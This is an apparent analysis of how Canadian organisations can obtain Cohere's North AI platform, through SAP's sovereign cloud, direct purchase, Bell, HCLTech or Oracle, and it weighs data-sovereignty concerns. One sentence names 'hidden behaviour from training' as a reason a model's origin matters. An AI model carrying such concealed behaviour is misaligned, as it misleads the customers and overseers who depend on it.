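Customers can choose the model for applications and agents they build themselves, but SAP chooses the model for each AI feature built into its products, and customers "cannot change or choose" it (SAP, 2026). A department could therefore run North on Command A+ while an AI feature in S/4HANA uses another company's model. If that model were Claude, a US order like the one in June could disable the feature while North kept working. SAP has not said which models its built-in features use in the Canadian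 sovereign cloud, and a department should find out before switching those features on.

North would also compete with SAP's own agents. As of May, SAP planned to release an Invoicing Assistant in June that would handle much of the accounts payable work. Its job would be similar to that of the invoice agent a department might build in North, and SAP can connect its assistant to SAP records more easily than Cohere can connect North. North's advantages are that it also works with documents outside SAP and that customers can run it privately.

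North could also work with SAP's agents. In October, SAP announced a gateway that lets other companies' agents call its own, with controls on access. North could then find a supplier's contract in a shared folder and ask an SAP agent to check an invoice from that supplier against it. SAP didn't say that North would use the gateway or that the gateway would be available in Canada.

SAP's chief financial officer, Dominik Asam, has explained why SAP wants Canadian models when it already has many others. He told Reuters on 22 October that customers regularly ask whether data used by a model could "end up in places where it shouldn't", EconoTimes reported. He said export controls and the European debate about sovereignty had brought such questions into decisions that also depend on price and performance.

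Asam said a US customer might refuse any component built with a Chinese model, and a national defence department would judge this differently from a small business. He thought open-weight models of any origin were acceptable for some back-office work, including SAP's own.

Asam's position is reasonable if the main worry is where data go. Any model can leak invoices if its machine is badly configured, but even a Chinese model can't send them to China from a machine with no outside connection. A model's origin still matters for other reasons, such as hidden behaviour from training and the supply of future versions, and these are better arguments for Cohere than the risk of leaks.

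Asam also said that SAP wanted model options from Europe and Canada and had recently signed agreements with government bodies and defence contractors, which he didn't name. One could be Canadian, but nothing in the report links the agreements to Cohere.

### Other ways to get Cohere's software

Canadians can buy North without waiting for SAP. Cohere has sold it directly since August 2025, and the Royal Bank of Canada was among its early users, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cohere launches its North AI productivity platform into general availability* (2025). The federal innovation department signed its own contract in March 2026, a month after the SAP announcement. North was evidently ready for some customers and Ottawa was willing to buy it, so the undelivered part of the partnership is more likely to be SAP's cloud or its connection to North.

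| Route | What the customer gets | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere directly | North, search software and models, including private installations | On sale |
| SAP | North in the Canadian sovereign cloud | Planned, with no date |
| Bell at Merritt | Cohere's models on Bell AI Fabric, without SAP | Planned |
| HCLTech | North adapted to particular industries | Planned, with no date |
| Oracle | Cohere's models, but not North | Listed for Oracle's cloud |

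Cohere offers private installations on a customer's own premises or in a closed-off part of a cloud. It also sells Model Vault, which provides dedicated computing for Cohere's models. A customer that buys directly from Cohere has to find the machines and staff, connect North to S/4HANA and arrange its own security approval. SAP promised to remove most of that work.

Bell's project at Merritt is a possible middle option, since the customer wouldn't need its own machines. The customer would still have to connect Cohere's models to its SAP records.

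HCLTech, an Indian systems integrator, could do the connecting, since it installs other companies' products and makes them work together. Cohere has chosen it as a preferred partner for Canada and Germany, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech and Cohere Plan Sovereign AI Projects in Canada and Germany* (2026). The companies announced on 17 November that they would start with insurance, financial services and manufacturing. One planned application would check insurance claims against rules that differ by jurisdiction, a problem in Canada, where provinces regulate much of the insurance business.

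HCLTech and Cohere named no customers and gave no deal value or date, so their announcement is about as vague as SAP's in February. They also want to sell to governments. A department that hired HCLTech would need to ask where the company's engineers work and what data they can see, because running the model in Canada does little to protect that data if someone abroad can log in to repair it.

Oracle's cloud is less suitable for a customer that wants Canadian control. In its 2026 documentation, Oracle lists Cohere's Command A, Embed 4 and Rerank 3.5, which are all older than the versions Cohere now sells. The customer would have to check that Oracle runs the chosen model in Canada, and even then Oracle is an American company subject to the CLOUD Act.

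For now, the choice depends mostly on how much a customer can do for itself. A bank with its own data centre and engineers can install North beside its SAP system and connect the two. A small provincial agency probably can't, and it would benefit most from the service SAP has yet to deliver.
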